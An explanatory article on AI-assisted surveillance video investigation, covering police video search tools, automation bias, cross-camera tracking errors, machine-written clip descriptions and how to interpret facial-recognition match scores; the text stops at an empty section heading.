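# AI leads and human conclusions in video investigation

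## Who does what in an AI-assisted video investigation

In an AI-assisted video investigation, software searches, sorts or describes surveillance footage so that a person can work out what happened and who was involved. Police forces and private security teams work this way. Their software can pick out everyone in a red coat, compare a face with a collection of known faces, link sightings of one person from several cameras (cross-camera tracking), or write a description of a clip.

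Usually, software supplies leads and people reach conclusions. A *lead* is a suggestion about who or what to look into, and it proves nothing until someone checks it. A *conclusion* is a finding that someone acts on, such as "this is the man" or "nothing happened here". The *operator* is the person who watches, searches or reviews the video, whether a police officer, a civilian employee or a guard.

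### A burglary in Barrow

On 14 April 2024 a burglar took a bank card and some clothes from a home in Barrow, a town in the north-west of England. The clothes included a black fleece with a rip close to the armpit. Cumbria Constabulary, in *CCTV analytical capability is helping police catch criminals and safeguard the vulnerable*, presents the case as a success for its new search software. (CCTV is closed-circuit television, the usual British term for surveillance cameras.)

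Human investigators begin by choosing which cameras' footage to request and for which hours. The College of Policing's *CCTV* (2024), the professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, advises that ten minutes either side of the reported time is usually enough if the time is known. If the crime happened while a property's owners were away, the window may be days long, and investigators have to work out the most likely part of it. The College gives the example of thefts from vehicles in a car park where the attendant was away only at lunch, so investigators would focus on the lunch break. Investigators also check the recorder's clock against a reliable one and save a master copy before anyone views the footage.

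In Barrow, the offender had used the stolen card at a newsagent, and CCTV showed a person in a black fleece. Someone has to interpret the evidence to conclude that this person paid with the card and that whoever paid was also the burglar.

For a second search, police ran 36 hours of footage from 12 cameras through BriefCam, a commercial product that labels each person by features such as sex, adult or child, colour and length of clothing, hat and backpack. An operator filters by those labels. Within minutes, the system had returned sightings of the suspect in numerous places. The constabulary stresses that the operator makes the "final decision" on whether a sighting shows the right person, though that decision is also an interpretation. Officers made the decision that changed the suspect's life when they arrested him.

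The arrest also produced the best evidence, because officers recovered the ripped fleece. The fleece is *corroboration*, meaning evidence for a lead that does not come from the machine's output. The detail of the rip came from the list of stolen property, and the card payment would have existed without any video search. The man pleaded guilty to burglary and fraud and received more than two years in prison. The constabulary doesn't say how officers identified him. That omission is unfortunate because a mistaken lead would have implicated a particular person at that step. Police forces choose which successes to publicize, so the case can't show how often such searches go wrong.

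The College wants a log of every viewing, with the reason for it, the cameras, what the viewer saw, how long they watched and when they took breaks. Supervisors should spot-check the logs. Defence lawyers can apply to see footage that the police never watched.

### The 800-hour claim

Forces bought such software because they had more footage than their staff could watch. In Penrith.town's *Cumbria First Police Force in UK to Integrate New AI CCTV System*, Andy Petty, who manages CCTV for the Cumbria force, describes his staff as "inundated" with video from police cameras, doorbells and shops.

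On 10 June 2026 the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that tests AI tools and spreads them among the 43 forces of England and Wales. The government's press release, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, gives an example from early trials: "800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case reviewed in 3 hours", followed by an early guilty plea. It doesn't name the force or the tool, or give an error rate or a comparison with human reviewers. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, published the same day, the minister, Sarah Jones, repeated the figure and reasonably described it as one of the "emerging stories from the trials".

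What the government reports, then, is a length of footage and a length of time. It is unclear whether the three hours cover the machine's processing, the people's checking, or both. Petty keeps these apart for a smaller job. Software took an hour and 20 minutes to process 250 hours of footage, operators found what they wanted a couple of minutes later, and they had wrapped up the whole job in an hour and 45 minutes. By hand, he reckons, it would have taken at least four or five days. (The same article also gives 230 hours for what looks like the same run, so these numbers are approximate.)

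Petty's estimate shows why the length of the footage is a poor baseline. Reviewing 250 hours of footage in an hour and 45 minutes is about 140 times faster than watching it all in real time, but his staff would not have spent 250 hours on it. If he means one person working five eight-hour days, manual review would have taken 40 hours. The software then made the job about 23 times faster, which is still a big saving. The 40-hour figure also implies that manual reviewers would not have watched everything in full. Viewers fast-forward, and the College warns that this skips frames. Petty says of human reviewers that "we are not that accurate when we do it". A fair test would give people and software the same footage and count what each missed. Neither the kidnapping claim nor the Cumbria figures include such a count.

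Some of this may improve. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing*, a three-force project due to finish in April 2026, aimed partly to develop standardised measures for judging these tools. This suggests that forces had no shared measures at the start of 2026.

In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the UK government expected AI to free 6 million police hours a year, partly through CCTV analysis. According to a footnote, officials took the average hours saved per pound in existing projects, mostly in redacting and triaging files, and applied it to the planned spending. They call the result "a rough approximation of magnitude". Hoskins and van Ark (2026), writing about research at the University of Manchester's Productivity Institute, call the predicted gains "unmapped and unproven". The 6 million figure is not evidence that video search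 saves time, though it may well save a great deal.

PoliceAI has £75 million over three years and is based in the College of Policing. In 2026–27 it is to pilot tools that triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence in up to ten forces, before a national rollout in 2027. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists rapid CCTV analysis among the first-year priorities and leaves operational decisions on AI output to each force's chief officer. Similarly, the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) describes CCTV analysis as a source of "early investigative leads" and says human judgement will "remain central".

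### What can go wrong with a human in the loop

The chiefs are promising a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong suggestion. Suppose the Barrow search had returned a different man in a black fleece, two streets away, and officers had arrested him on his clothing alone. Petty points out how little clothing proves: "we all own a red top and blue jeans". At the PoliceAI launch, Jones mentioned a real commission error, though it involved text, not video. An AI model invented a Maccabi Tel Aviv football match, and a force in the West Midlands used it in its decision-making.

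An *omission error* occurs when an operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the burglar had taken off the fleece and walked past the ninth camera in a white T-shirt. A search for black tops would skip him, and an operator who looked only at the results would report that he never went that way.

Omission errors are harder to catch because, although a wrongly arrested man can protest and produce an alibi, nobody knows to object when the software fails to show a relevant clip. This matters most when police are trying to confirm that something is absent from the footage. Liverpool John Moores University's *Forensic science proves case in murder trial* describes how the university's researchers helped London's Metropolitan Police prepare a murder case for trial. The police had their suspect and needed to discount any others, so the researchers applied computer vision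 to the CCTV. If software used in this way overlooks a second person near the scene, the defence loses a possible line of argument and the reviewer has no image to check.

### Four stages of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people share with machines into four stages. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

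| Stage | In a video investigation | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Recording; cutting the footage down to the clips an operator sees | Cameras and software, within limits that people set |
| Analysing information | Labelling clothes and vehicles, ranking faces by likeness, linking sightings across cameras, describing a clip in words | Software first, then an operator |
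| Choosing a decision | Settling whether this is the man, and whether to arrest him, ban him or drop the matter | People, often from a short list that software drew up |
| Acting | Stopping, ejecting, arresting, charging | People |

They also set out ten levels of automation for choosing a decision. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides and acts without regard to the human. A face search that reduces a large collection to a few candidates is at about the third level, where the computer narrows the options. The textbook "human in the loop" arrangement is the fifth level, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.

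Today's video tools are therefore heavily automated at the first two stages and barely at the last two, which are the stages that official promises about human judgement cover. But the first stage affects all the later ones. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish highlighting, which marks some items and leaves the rest in view, from filtering, which shows the operator only the selected items. A search by clothing colour is a filter, so the operator deciding whether a person is the one being sought has only what the first two stages passed on.

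People were still doing a lot of the work of identifying suspects from images at the Metropolitan Police in the year to March 2025. The New Statesman (2026) reports that the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects that year and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition accounted for 2,126 of those identifications, about a fifth. The founder of the force's "super-recogniser" unit, whose officers match faces by eye, obtained the figures and has a stake in the comparison. The totals also don't show which images were hard to identify.

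### Live or recorded, guard or police

One of the two kinds of video work in Cumbria is *live monitoring*, where an operator, or software that raises alerts, looks for trouble as it happens. According to Cumbria Constabulary, a monitoring unit at police headquarters watches and controls 125 camera feeds around the clock. Nobody knows in advance what the trouble will be, someone has to respond within minutes, and operators can't stay attentive for as long as the feeds run. With live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, a commission error can lead officers to stop an innocent person in the street moments later.

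*Searching recordings* starts from a known event and a question, as the Barrow search did. An operator can rewind, widen the hours, or try a white T-shirt instead of a black fleece. A bad search can be corrected only if someone suspects the problem while the footage still exists, which in Cumbria is 30 days unless the police need it as evidence.

Private security and police work differ mainly in what follows from a conclusion. A guard may watch someone, ask them to leave, ban them from the shop or call the police, and the guard's employer largely decides how certain the guard must be. A police conclusion can lead to prosecution. The College expects investigators to gather material whether it points towards or away from a suspect, and a defence lawyer may ask how long the viewer watched without a break. Someone wrongly banned from a shop will rarely get to challenge the evidence in this way.

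According to *Software solution sees force save £1m* (Thompson, 2021), retailers in the Durham police area can report shoplifting and send CCTV files through one shared system, which had handled 5,800 pieces of footage since 2018. Presumably, a shop employee usually chooses the clip before a detective sees it.

### Seeing only the selection

People were selecting footage long before AI did. Shops choose which clips to hand over, and detectives choose to watch ten minutes either side of an incident. The College of Policing accepts that investigators must weigh the risk of missing something against keeping the effort proportionate. A detective who chooses to watch only the footage from an attendant's lunch break can write down why, and a colleague or defence lawyer can dispute the reason. But when software labels a black fleece as dark blue and leaves it out of the results, no one has chosen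 to exclude it, so there is no reason to dispute.

AI also changes how much footage detectives watch. In Police1's *Using AI for good*, Rob Gerber, a former detective who works for the software company Veritone, says detectives review "those 45 seconds instead of those 100 hours", or one part in 8,000. He also insists that a human has to stay in the loop and make sure the work is correct. From 45 seconds of video, a detective can check whether the man on the screen fits the description, but not whether the rest of the footage contains a better suspect or an innocent explanation. It is therefore unclear whether a person who sees only what the machine selected can still judge independently.

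## How software turns footage into leads

Most search products do the bulk of their processing before anyone enters a query. While the cameras record, small models scan the video and store descriptions of it in an index. When an operator types a query, the software searches the index and returns a handful of clips.

Nikolay Sapunov (2026), who runs the video-software company Fora Soft, attributes this design to cost. Sixteen cameras filming at 15 frames a second produce about 10.4 million frames in a 12-hour night. A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and can describe footage or answer questions about it. Running one on every frame would cost about $5,200 a night at the price he assumes, a twentieth of a cent per image. So the vision-language model processes only about ten clips per query. The system's cheapest models select those clips, and any clip they leave out never reaches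 the most capable model.

### Finding people and reading plates

The software first detects objects in each frame and marks them with boxes. Each box has a label, such as "person" or "car", along with a camera and a time. Some software adds attributes, as BriefCam did with clothing in the Barrow burglary, and some reads number plates. Operators then search these records. Wilson (2026), in *The Limits of AI in Video Forensic Search*, quotes Hans Kahler of the security company Brivo as saying, "you're actually not searching the video; you're searching the data".

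A detector can mistake a shadow for a person, which an operator will notice on playing the clip. It can also miss a person, who then has no entry in the index and won't appear in any later search. The recording still shows the person, but the search results give the operator no reason to open it. Chris Garner of Salient Systems, another supplier, told Wilson that customers often blame the search tool for misses caused by the camera's own analytics.

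Plate readers make mistakes at this step too. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* reproduces a writer's account of being arrested over a Range Rover. Police were looking for the plates 34 03 DTM, and the writer's car had 34 10 DTM, with the middle digits in small type. Someone had entered the wanted plates as 34 DTM. Software from Flock Safety, an American company that supplies police with plate readers and cameras, also skipped the small digits, so it matched the two and alerted the police. An officer who compared the alert with the police record would have found 34 DTM in both, and would have had to look at the plate itself to see that digits were missing.

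### Turning pictures and words into vectors

Labels help only with questions the software's maker foresaw. To search by photograph or free description, the software needs to compare any picture with any other. A neural network turns a cropped image of one person into a *vector*, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Training moves pictures of the same person close together on that map and pictures of different people apart.

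Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the *similarity score* as s = 1 − d, where d is the distance between two vectors. The software calculates s between the operator's picture and every stored picture, then lists the results from highest to lowest. The score measures how similar two images are by the software's comparison, not the probability that they show the same person.

Text search works in a similar way. A network trained on captioned pictures places words and pictures on the same map, so that "red jacket" lands near pictures of red jackets. Sapunov says every natural-language video search product on sale in 2026 indexes footage first and reads a few clips later. *Genetec adds AI tools to speed video incident review* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one such product, from the security software company Genetec, that accepts an approximate time or a detail of clothing and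 searches across sites and camera brands. American police already search Flock's footage for people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports queries such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat".

A ranking always has a top result, so if nobody in a red jacket passed the cameras, the software can still return the closest matches, perhaps people in orange or maroon, unless it applies a minimum score. An operator can see that those results are poor. The error is much harder to spot when the search is for one particular man and the top result is somebody else of the same build in a similar coat. The operator also can't see who ranked just below the last result on the screen.

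Researchers mostly grade these systems by *mean average precision*. Suppose the stored pictures include two of the right man, and a search ranks them first and fourth. The first result is right (100%), and two of the first four are right (50%), so the search scores the average, 75%. The system's grade is the mean score over all searches. A search for someone who isn't in the collection can't be scored, because there is no right picture to find. This is a drawback for police, who often don't know whether their suspect walked past a camera.

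Balasubramanian ran 11 models on nine collections of pictures. CLIP-ReID, the best overall, scored 66% on the collection it had trained on, 39% on pictures from an underground station and 14% on a collection full of half-hidden people and odd camera angles. A much smaller model, OSNet, scored 84% on pictures from one university campus and 3% on a larger collection from 15 cameras indoors and outdoors. A supplier could honestly quote the 84%, but a hospital in another country could learn almost nothing from it about how well OSNet would work there.

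General-purpose networks that match pictures with captions mostly do worse. The standard CLIP models, which Sapunov gives as an example of a tool for indexing footage, scored under 3% on all nine collections in Balasubramanian's tests. A network that is useful for finding red jackets may still be very bad at distinguishing between two men wearing them.

Specialised systems also rely heavily on clothing. The PRCC test collection has one version in which people wear the same clothes on different cameras and another in which they change. On the same-clothes version, *MINER* (2026) reports that seven methods put a correct picture first every time, and its own system has a mean average precision of 99%. On the clothing-change version, the best figure in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) was 46%. So searching one afternoon's footage for a man who keeps his coat on may work very well, at least in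 decent light. In bad light, a dark silhouette on a bicycle led a baseline system in *Thinking Before Matching* to rank the wrong person first.

### Linking sightings across cameras

In cross-camera tracking, the software first joins the boxes in successive frames from one camera into a short track. It then compares tracks from different cameras and gives the same identity number to those that seem to belong together, so the operator gets a route. Genetec's version draws the movement, which Lagonsin says leaves investigators with less video to watch when they reconstruct an incident.

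Where two cameras' views overlap, the software can use position to match people, because two detections at the same spot at the same moment are probably the same person. Many sites have gaps between views. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) explains that a person's path then breaks into fragments, which the software has to match despite changes in appearance and obstructed views. Garner calls this the "core unsolved problem" in reconstructing events from video.

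Software can get a link wrong in two ways. It can give two people the same identity, which is called a *false join*, or give one person two identities, which is called a *broken track*. A maker who sets the software to require a closer resemblance will get fewer false joins but more broken tracks. Broken tracks are easier to notice than false joins, which produce a route that looks complete. When a track breaks, the route stops as the person walks out of one view, and the operator knows to look for them.

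The AI City Challenge, a yearly research competition, scores detection and association separately. *Association accuracy* measures how well a system keeps one identity on one person. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) describes a system tested on the 2025 contest's data, with a detection accuracy of 83%. With a baseline method for joining tracks, its association accuracy was only 28.5%, and the team's improvements raised that to 57.8%. (Association accuracy compares whole tracks frame by frame, so this doesn't mean that 42% of the links were wrong.)

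Tracking across cameras may be harder at real sites than in the 2025 contest. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) notes that the contest used synthetic scenes with at least partly overlapping camera views, clean labels, and none of the blur and compression of real recordings. *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) reported that most failures on real campus cameras came from different people who looked alike. Matching has improved since then, but hospital or warehouse staff in the same uniform may still be hard to tell apart.

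Suppliers may instead quote a count of *identity switches*, moments when the software moves an identity number from one person to another. A low count can still include a long error, since one switch at 8:15 in the morning could put the wrong person in every clip until the evening. *OmniGlimpse* (2026) points out that the standard count doesn't measure how many frames have the wrong identity, and for this reason *FC-Track* (2026) measures how long each wrong identity lasts.

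### A journey nobody made

Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* describes a hypothetical case. At 8:14 a hospital camera records someone entering the pharmacy, and at 8:20 another records a nurse crossing the lobby. No camera covers the corridor in between. The tracking software gives both people the same identity number, so a security officer sees one continuous route from the pharmacy to the lobby.

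Suppose drugs are missing from the pharmacy. The officer carefully replays both clips. Both are genuine, and six minutes is a reasonable time for the walk. The person at the pharmacy door has the nurse's build and uniform. But that resemblance is presumably why the software joined the clips, so the officer noticing it too is weaker evidence than it seems. Watching the clips again can't reveal the mistake unless both show a face or some other distinctive detail.

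An investigator who accepts the false join will believe the nurse entered the pharmacy and have no reason to ask where anyone else went. The commission error about the nurse has therefore also caused an omission error about the real visitor.

The evidence that could distinguish the two people is outside the clips. The pharmacy's door log might show another employee's card, or a ward rota might place the nurse upstairs at 8:14. A third camera might have recorded someone else leaving the pharmacy at 8:17. An officer will look for these things if the screen shows a six-minute gap, but a continuous line across the floor plan doesn't prompt the officer to look.

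Standard tests don't cover gaps between cameras. MOTChallenge, a well-known tracking benchmark, assigns a new identity number when someone leaves the view and reappears, according to Eurasia Review. The original scope of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's test of faces in video excluded tracking across successive cameras. A supplier can therefore do well on both even if nobody has tested its software across such a gap. Eurasia Review recommends realistic trials that count false joins and broken tracks separately. That seems right, because a low number of broken tracks could hide false joins in a single combined score.

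### How errors add up

A longer route is more likely to contain an error. Suppose software links sightings from seven cameras, which takes six links, and each link is right 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, the chance that the whole route is right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With 14 links, that chance falls below half.

The 95% is an illustrative assumption, and none of the benchmark scores above translates directly into it. Real links probably don't fail independently, since a crowd or a dim stairwell can cause several to fail at once. If failures cluster like this, more than 74% of six-link routes may be entirely correct, but the incorrect ones will tend to contain several errors.

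The position of an error also matters. If the second link wrongly jumps to the nurse, the next four may follow her clearly and accurately, so most of the route will show the wrong person. An operator who spot-checks the last few links will find nothing wrong with them. The operator has to check all six pairs of neighbouring clips to verify the route.

### Letting a language model plan the search

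Newer products use a language model to control the earlier tools. The operator asks a question in ordinary words, and the model breaks it into searches, runs them, and uses the results to choose the next step. Developers call such a system an *agent*.

Sapunov gives an invented example in which someone asks whether anything unusual happened at a loading bay overnight. The detector has logged 14 sightings of people. The agent has a stored note that headlights cause false detections on camera 3 after 23:00, so it sets six sightings aside as probable glare. It sends the other eight to a vision-language model, which describes six as staff, one as a fox, and one as a person in dark clothes who carried a box to the bay door at 23:14. The agent writes a paragraph, attaches three clips, and leaves the decision to a human.

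Sapunov means this as a model of good design, and in many ways it is. But the person with the box also came after 23:00. On camera 3, that person might have been among the six sightings the agent set aside, and the security manager would have received a report of only staff and a fox. To notice the omission, the manager would need to see the list of discarded sightings and why the agent discarded them, as well as the three clips it kept.

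Flock has built an AI planner, OS Investigate, that can start an investigation without a suspect. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* describes how the WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed it in August 2026 from files that Flock's login pages exposed. The tool can connect vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases. Fourteen of the ready-made prompts that WIRED examined need no plate, name or physical description. The officer gives a place, a time and a kind of behaviour, and the tool lists the matching people or vehicles.

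One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another maps the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them. Flock told WIRED that it is developing the tool with a small group of police partners and that the tool's capabilities may change before any wider release. The company didn't dispute the features. The files didn't include the model's instructions or the checks that run on Flock's servers, so WIRED couldn't determine from its reconstruction how often the tool produces bad leads or how many it blocks.

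Many innocent people visit three shops in three days. An officer who sees one car on a list can't tell how many ordinary shoppers also fit the description unless the software reports that number. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, raised a similar objection to Flock's earlier searches for vehicles often seen together, arguing that they use cameras "to generate suspicion". Police have always looked for patterns, and an unexpected one can solve a case. But the Barrow search began with a burglary and a stolen fleece, while a search for patterns may begin without a known crime or a particular item to look for.

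The wording of a request also affects what a model returns. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, told WIRED that asking a model whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce different results from telling it to find some. Flock's search interface warns officers that AI makes mistakes, but according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, the interface gives them no real way to judge how inaccurate a result might be.

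### Machine descriptions of video

The last step is to produce a written account of the clips. Genetec's tools summarize clips and arrange the evidence as a storyboard. The company says operators keep control. Ambient.ai, a Californian security company, says its case tool can generate an editable narrative with one click from the clips an operator has collected. Neither company has published an error rate with these claims.

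Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested the simpler question of whether a vision-language model can recognise a crime in surveillance footage. They took one frame a second from recordings of real incidents and asked four models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed fighting. They checked 5,909 frames by hand. As a control, they asked the models the same questions about 50 ordinary videos.

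| Model | Relevant frames flagged | Irrelevant frames flagged | Crime videos with at least one flag | Ordinary videos with at least one flag, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 67% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 74% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 96% | 39% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 99% | 62% |

InstructBLIP found nearly all the relevant frames because it answered yes for nearly every frame. Qwen2.5-VL was the most selective, and the researchers prefer it for forensic work. It missed three-quarters of the relevant frames, but one flag can still lead an operator to an incident that lasts for many frames. However, it flagged nothing in a third of the crime videos. It flagged something in only 23% of the shooting videos, so an operator who took the absence of a flag to mean there was no shooting would have been wrong about more than three-quarters of them.

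False flags come with a frame that the operator can inspect. The models also produce a confidence figure, which measures how strongly a model favoured the words in its answer. Cavasin and colleagues use this figure to sort flags for human review and don't treat it as the probability that a crime occurred.

All four models are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and they processed single frames, so they couldn't use motion. Larger models of 2026 probably do better, but they cost more to run over a whole site's footage, which gives suppliers a reason to use small ones.

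A written description can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no answer. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sorts invented details, which researchers call *hallucinations*, into types, including objects that aren't there, wrong counts, wrong actions, and events in reverse order. In a police case, reversing the order of events could make a man who was defending himself look like the attacker.

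Models also tend to fill in what usually happens. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of this research, describes tests for this. In one, a model may claim that a watermelon broke after someone shot it, although the video shows it intact. Another uses more than 60,000 samples from edited videos to test whether models ignore an inserted clip that contradicts the surrounding story. Similarly, if security footage shows a hooded man beside a window that is already broken, a model may report that he broke it.

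The operator can catch such a mistake by replaying the clip and checking each claim against it. Omissions are harder to catch this way. If the summary leaves out a second man at the edge of the frame, it can be misleading even though every sentence in it is true.

### When a lead has become a conclusion

A report might say "the suspect then entered the pharmacy" when the camera may have recorded only a person in blue walking through a door. "Suspect" identifies that person as the one under investigation, and "then" implies that the same person appeared in the previous clip. Software may have supplied both findings, about identity and movement, from two vectors that were close together. Eurasia Review notes of the hospital case that "a nurse appears in the lobby" reports an observation, while "the nurse left the pharmacy" asserts a journey that no camera recorded.

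A lead is in effect a conclusion, whatever the software calls it, when the next reader would act on it without going back to the footage. For example, a guard starting the next shift might read that the suspect entered the pharmacy and stop the nurse at the door. Similarly, an officer who receives three names from OS Investigate, with addresses and lists of relatives, has three people to visit.

Editable text is meant to prevent this, and it may if the operator rewrites the claims that go beyond the footage. But the draft already assigns identities and orders the clips, so the operator would have to take that account apart again. Machine-written text already enters official records. A Texas police report covered in 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* includes an acknowledgement that it was generated by Draft One, a product that writes reports from body-camera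 audio.

Correcting a link in the tracking system doesn't correct a report that already includes the resulting claim. If the operator rejects the link between the pharmacy and the lobby at nine o'clock, the route will disappear from the screen, but the shift report will still place the nurse in the pharmacy until someone remembers to change it.

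## What a match score says about a suspect

Barrow's search for a black fleece returned clips of someone unidentified. A face search can produce a stronger-looking lead than a clothing search because the result comes with a name, and an officer can visit the named person the same day. The software prints a similarity score beside the name, but the officer can't tell from the score alone how likely it is that this is the right person.

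### From probe image to candidate list

The *probe image* is the picture of the unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. The *gallery* is the collection of known faces, such as photographs that police took after arrests. Software typically scores the probe against every face in the gallery, and the operator sees a *candidate list* with the most similar face first. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in a Detroit wrongful-arrest lawsuit, points out that the right person may be anywhere on this list, or not on it at all.

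Police can set up the search in two ways. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the American standards institute that runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, illustrates both with made-up scores. In the first, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, eight in this example, however low they score. In the second, it returns only candidates whose scores reach a *threshold*. The top two candidates in the example score 3.142 and 2.998, so with a threshold of 3.0 the software returns only the first.

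A face search without a threshold always returns candidates, so if the offender isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong. NIST says a human investigation is then needed to "exonerate" them, even though nothing but their faces connects them to the crime.

### Why 98 is not 98%

Each developer chooses its own scale for scores. NIST mentions scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000, and warns against reading any of them as the probability of a match. A score of 98 on a scale of 0 to 100 is easy to misread this way because it looks like a percentage. Two tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, show how arbitrary the numbers are. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec algorithm then used to search the UK's Police National Database, with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial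 Recognition Algorithm* (2025) examined its intended replacement, for which a good threshold was about 3,500.

The probability also depends on facts outside the two pictures, so a better scale wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a burglar's face scores 98 against one man's arrest photograph. If the burglar must be one of 20 people who had a key, and this man is the only one of them who looks similar, he is probably the burglar. But with the same pictures and the same score, he can't be the burglar if the burglar could be anyone and has never been arrested.

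Some developers also adjust each score according to the other faces in the gallery, so the same pair of pictures can score differently in two searches. A high score can accurately measure likeness even when the pictures show two different people. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers for the Cognitec test included identical twins, whose scores against each other fell within the usual range for two pictures of one person.

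### How many wrong people to expect

To work out what a reported candidate is worth, an investigator needs two error rates, both of which depend on the threshold:

- The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold.
- The *missed match rate* is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to report them.

Even a low false match rate can produce false candidates in a large gallery, because the rate applies to each comparison and a search makes one comparison for every face. The expected number of false candidates is the gallery size multiplied by the false match rate. For example, with a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 250,000 faces, the expected number is 2.5 per search.

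Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the offender is in the gallery, and a 90% chance that the search reports him if he is (a missed match rate of 10%). The expected number of true candidates is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Over 1,000 such searches, police would receive about 450 right names and 2,500 wrong ones, so about 15% of reported candidates would be right:

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 2.5) ≈ 15%

With a gallery ten times larger and everything else the same, the search produces on average 25 false candidates and still only 0.45 true ones, so about 2% of reported candidates are right. A larger gallery is more likely to include the offender, but even if he were certain to be in it, the share that are right would rise only to about 3.5%.

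These percentages are averages over everyone on the list, and the top candidate should be more likely than average to be the offender. If the offender always ranked first when the search returned him, the top candidate in the smaller gallery would be the offender a little under half the time. The calculation also treats all comparisons as equally likely to go wrong, although some are more error-prone than others.

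A list that is 85% wrong can still be very useful because it narrows 250,000 people to about three. Suppose the footage also shows a tattoo on the burglar's wrist, and one person in 100 in the gallery has a similar one. Checking for it would keep the true candidates and cut the expected number of false ones from 2.5 to 0.025, so a candidate with the tattoo would be the burglar about 95% of the time, or about 64% in the larger gallery. A matching jawline would help far less because, like the nurse's uniform in the hospital example, it is part of the likeness that the software has already selected for.

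### Test results and CCTV pictures

Published accuracy figures are very high. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that an algorithm from biometrics company Idemia matched 99.88% correctly in NIST's test with 12 million arrest photographs. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in NIST's latest tests on arrest photographs, including the 12-million gallery, and over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. NIST's summary, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as "very accurate" and increasingly tolerant of poor-quality pictures.

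A figure like 99.88% describes searches for people who are in the gallery. A separate test is needed to measure how often the software names someone when the right person is absent. The National Physical Laboratory ran both tests on the Cognitec algorithm, using photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with thresholds applied.

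| Threshold | Person in gallery: search found them | Person absent: search named someone anyway | Same, white men | Same, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra offender per 100 searches for people in the gallery, but it also returns a false match in about 30 more of every 100 searches for people who aren't there. The extra identifications don't seem worth the extra false matches, at least on these photographs.

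The Police National Database has some 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the test gallery. If the number of false candidates grows in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would produce nearly three per search. That estimate is probably too high, because the laboratory balanced its gallery by sex and ethnicity, whereas white men made up 69% of the arrests in its comparison figures, and the test recorded no false positives for white men at 0.80. NIST also notes that some search algorithms keep their false alarms roughly level as the gallery grows. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the 2.7% figure carries over to a gallery of 19 million.

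The test photographs also differ from shop camera footage. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent" arrest photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The National Physical Laboratory used selfies and outdoor snapshots as well as custody-style pictures, but every face was in focus, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. For most types of picture, the photographers took another if the first was blurred. A shop camera near the ceiling may record a few dozen pixels of a moving face under a cap, and investigators cannot retake the picture.

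According to NIST, poor pictures make missed matches more common. Their effect on false matches varies by algorithm and can go either way. The National Physical Laboratory adds that picture quality can shift the scores of both right and wrong pairs, so police may need a different threshold for different kinds of image. A threshold that works well on selfies might discard most of the right answers when the probe comes from CCTV. The laboratory's earlier *Equitability study* (2023) of another algorithm did discuss retrospective searches with challenging pictures. Its published 2025 results for the police database don't include any, which is a serious gap because CCTV is one of the main sources of probe images. (Later sections describe arrests that followed searches with poor ones.)

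### Who ends up on the list by mistake

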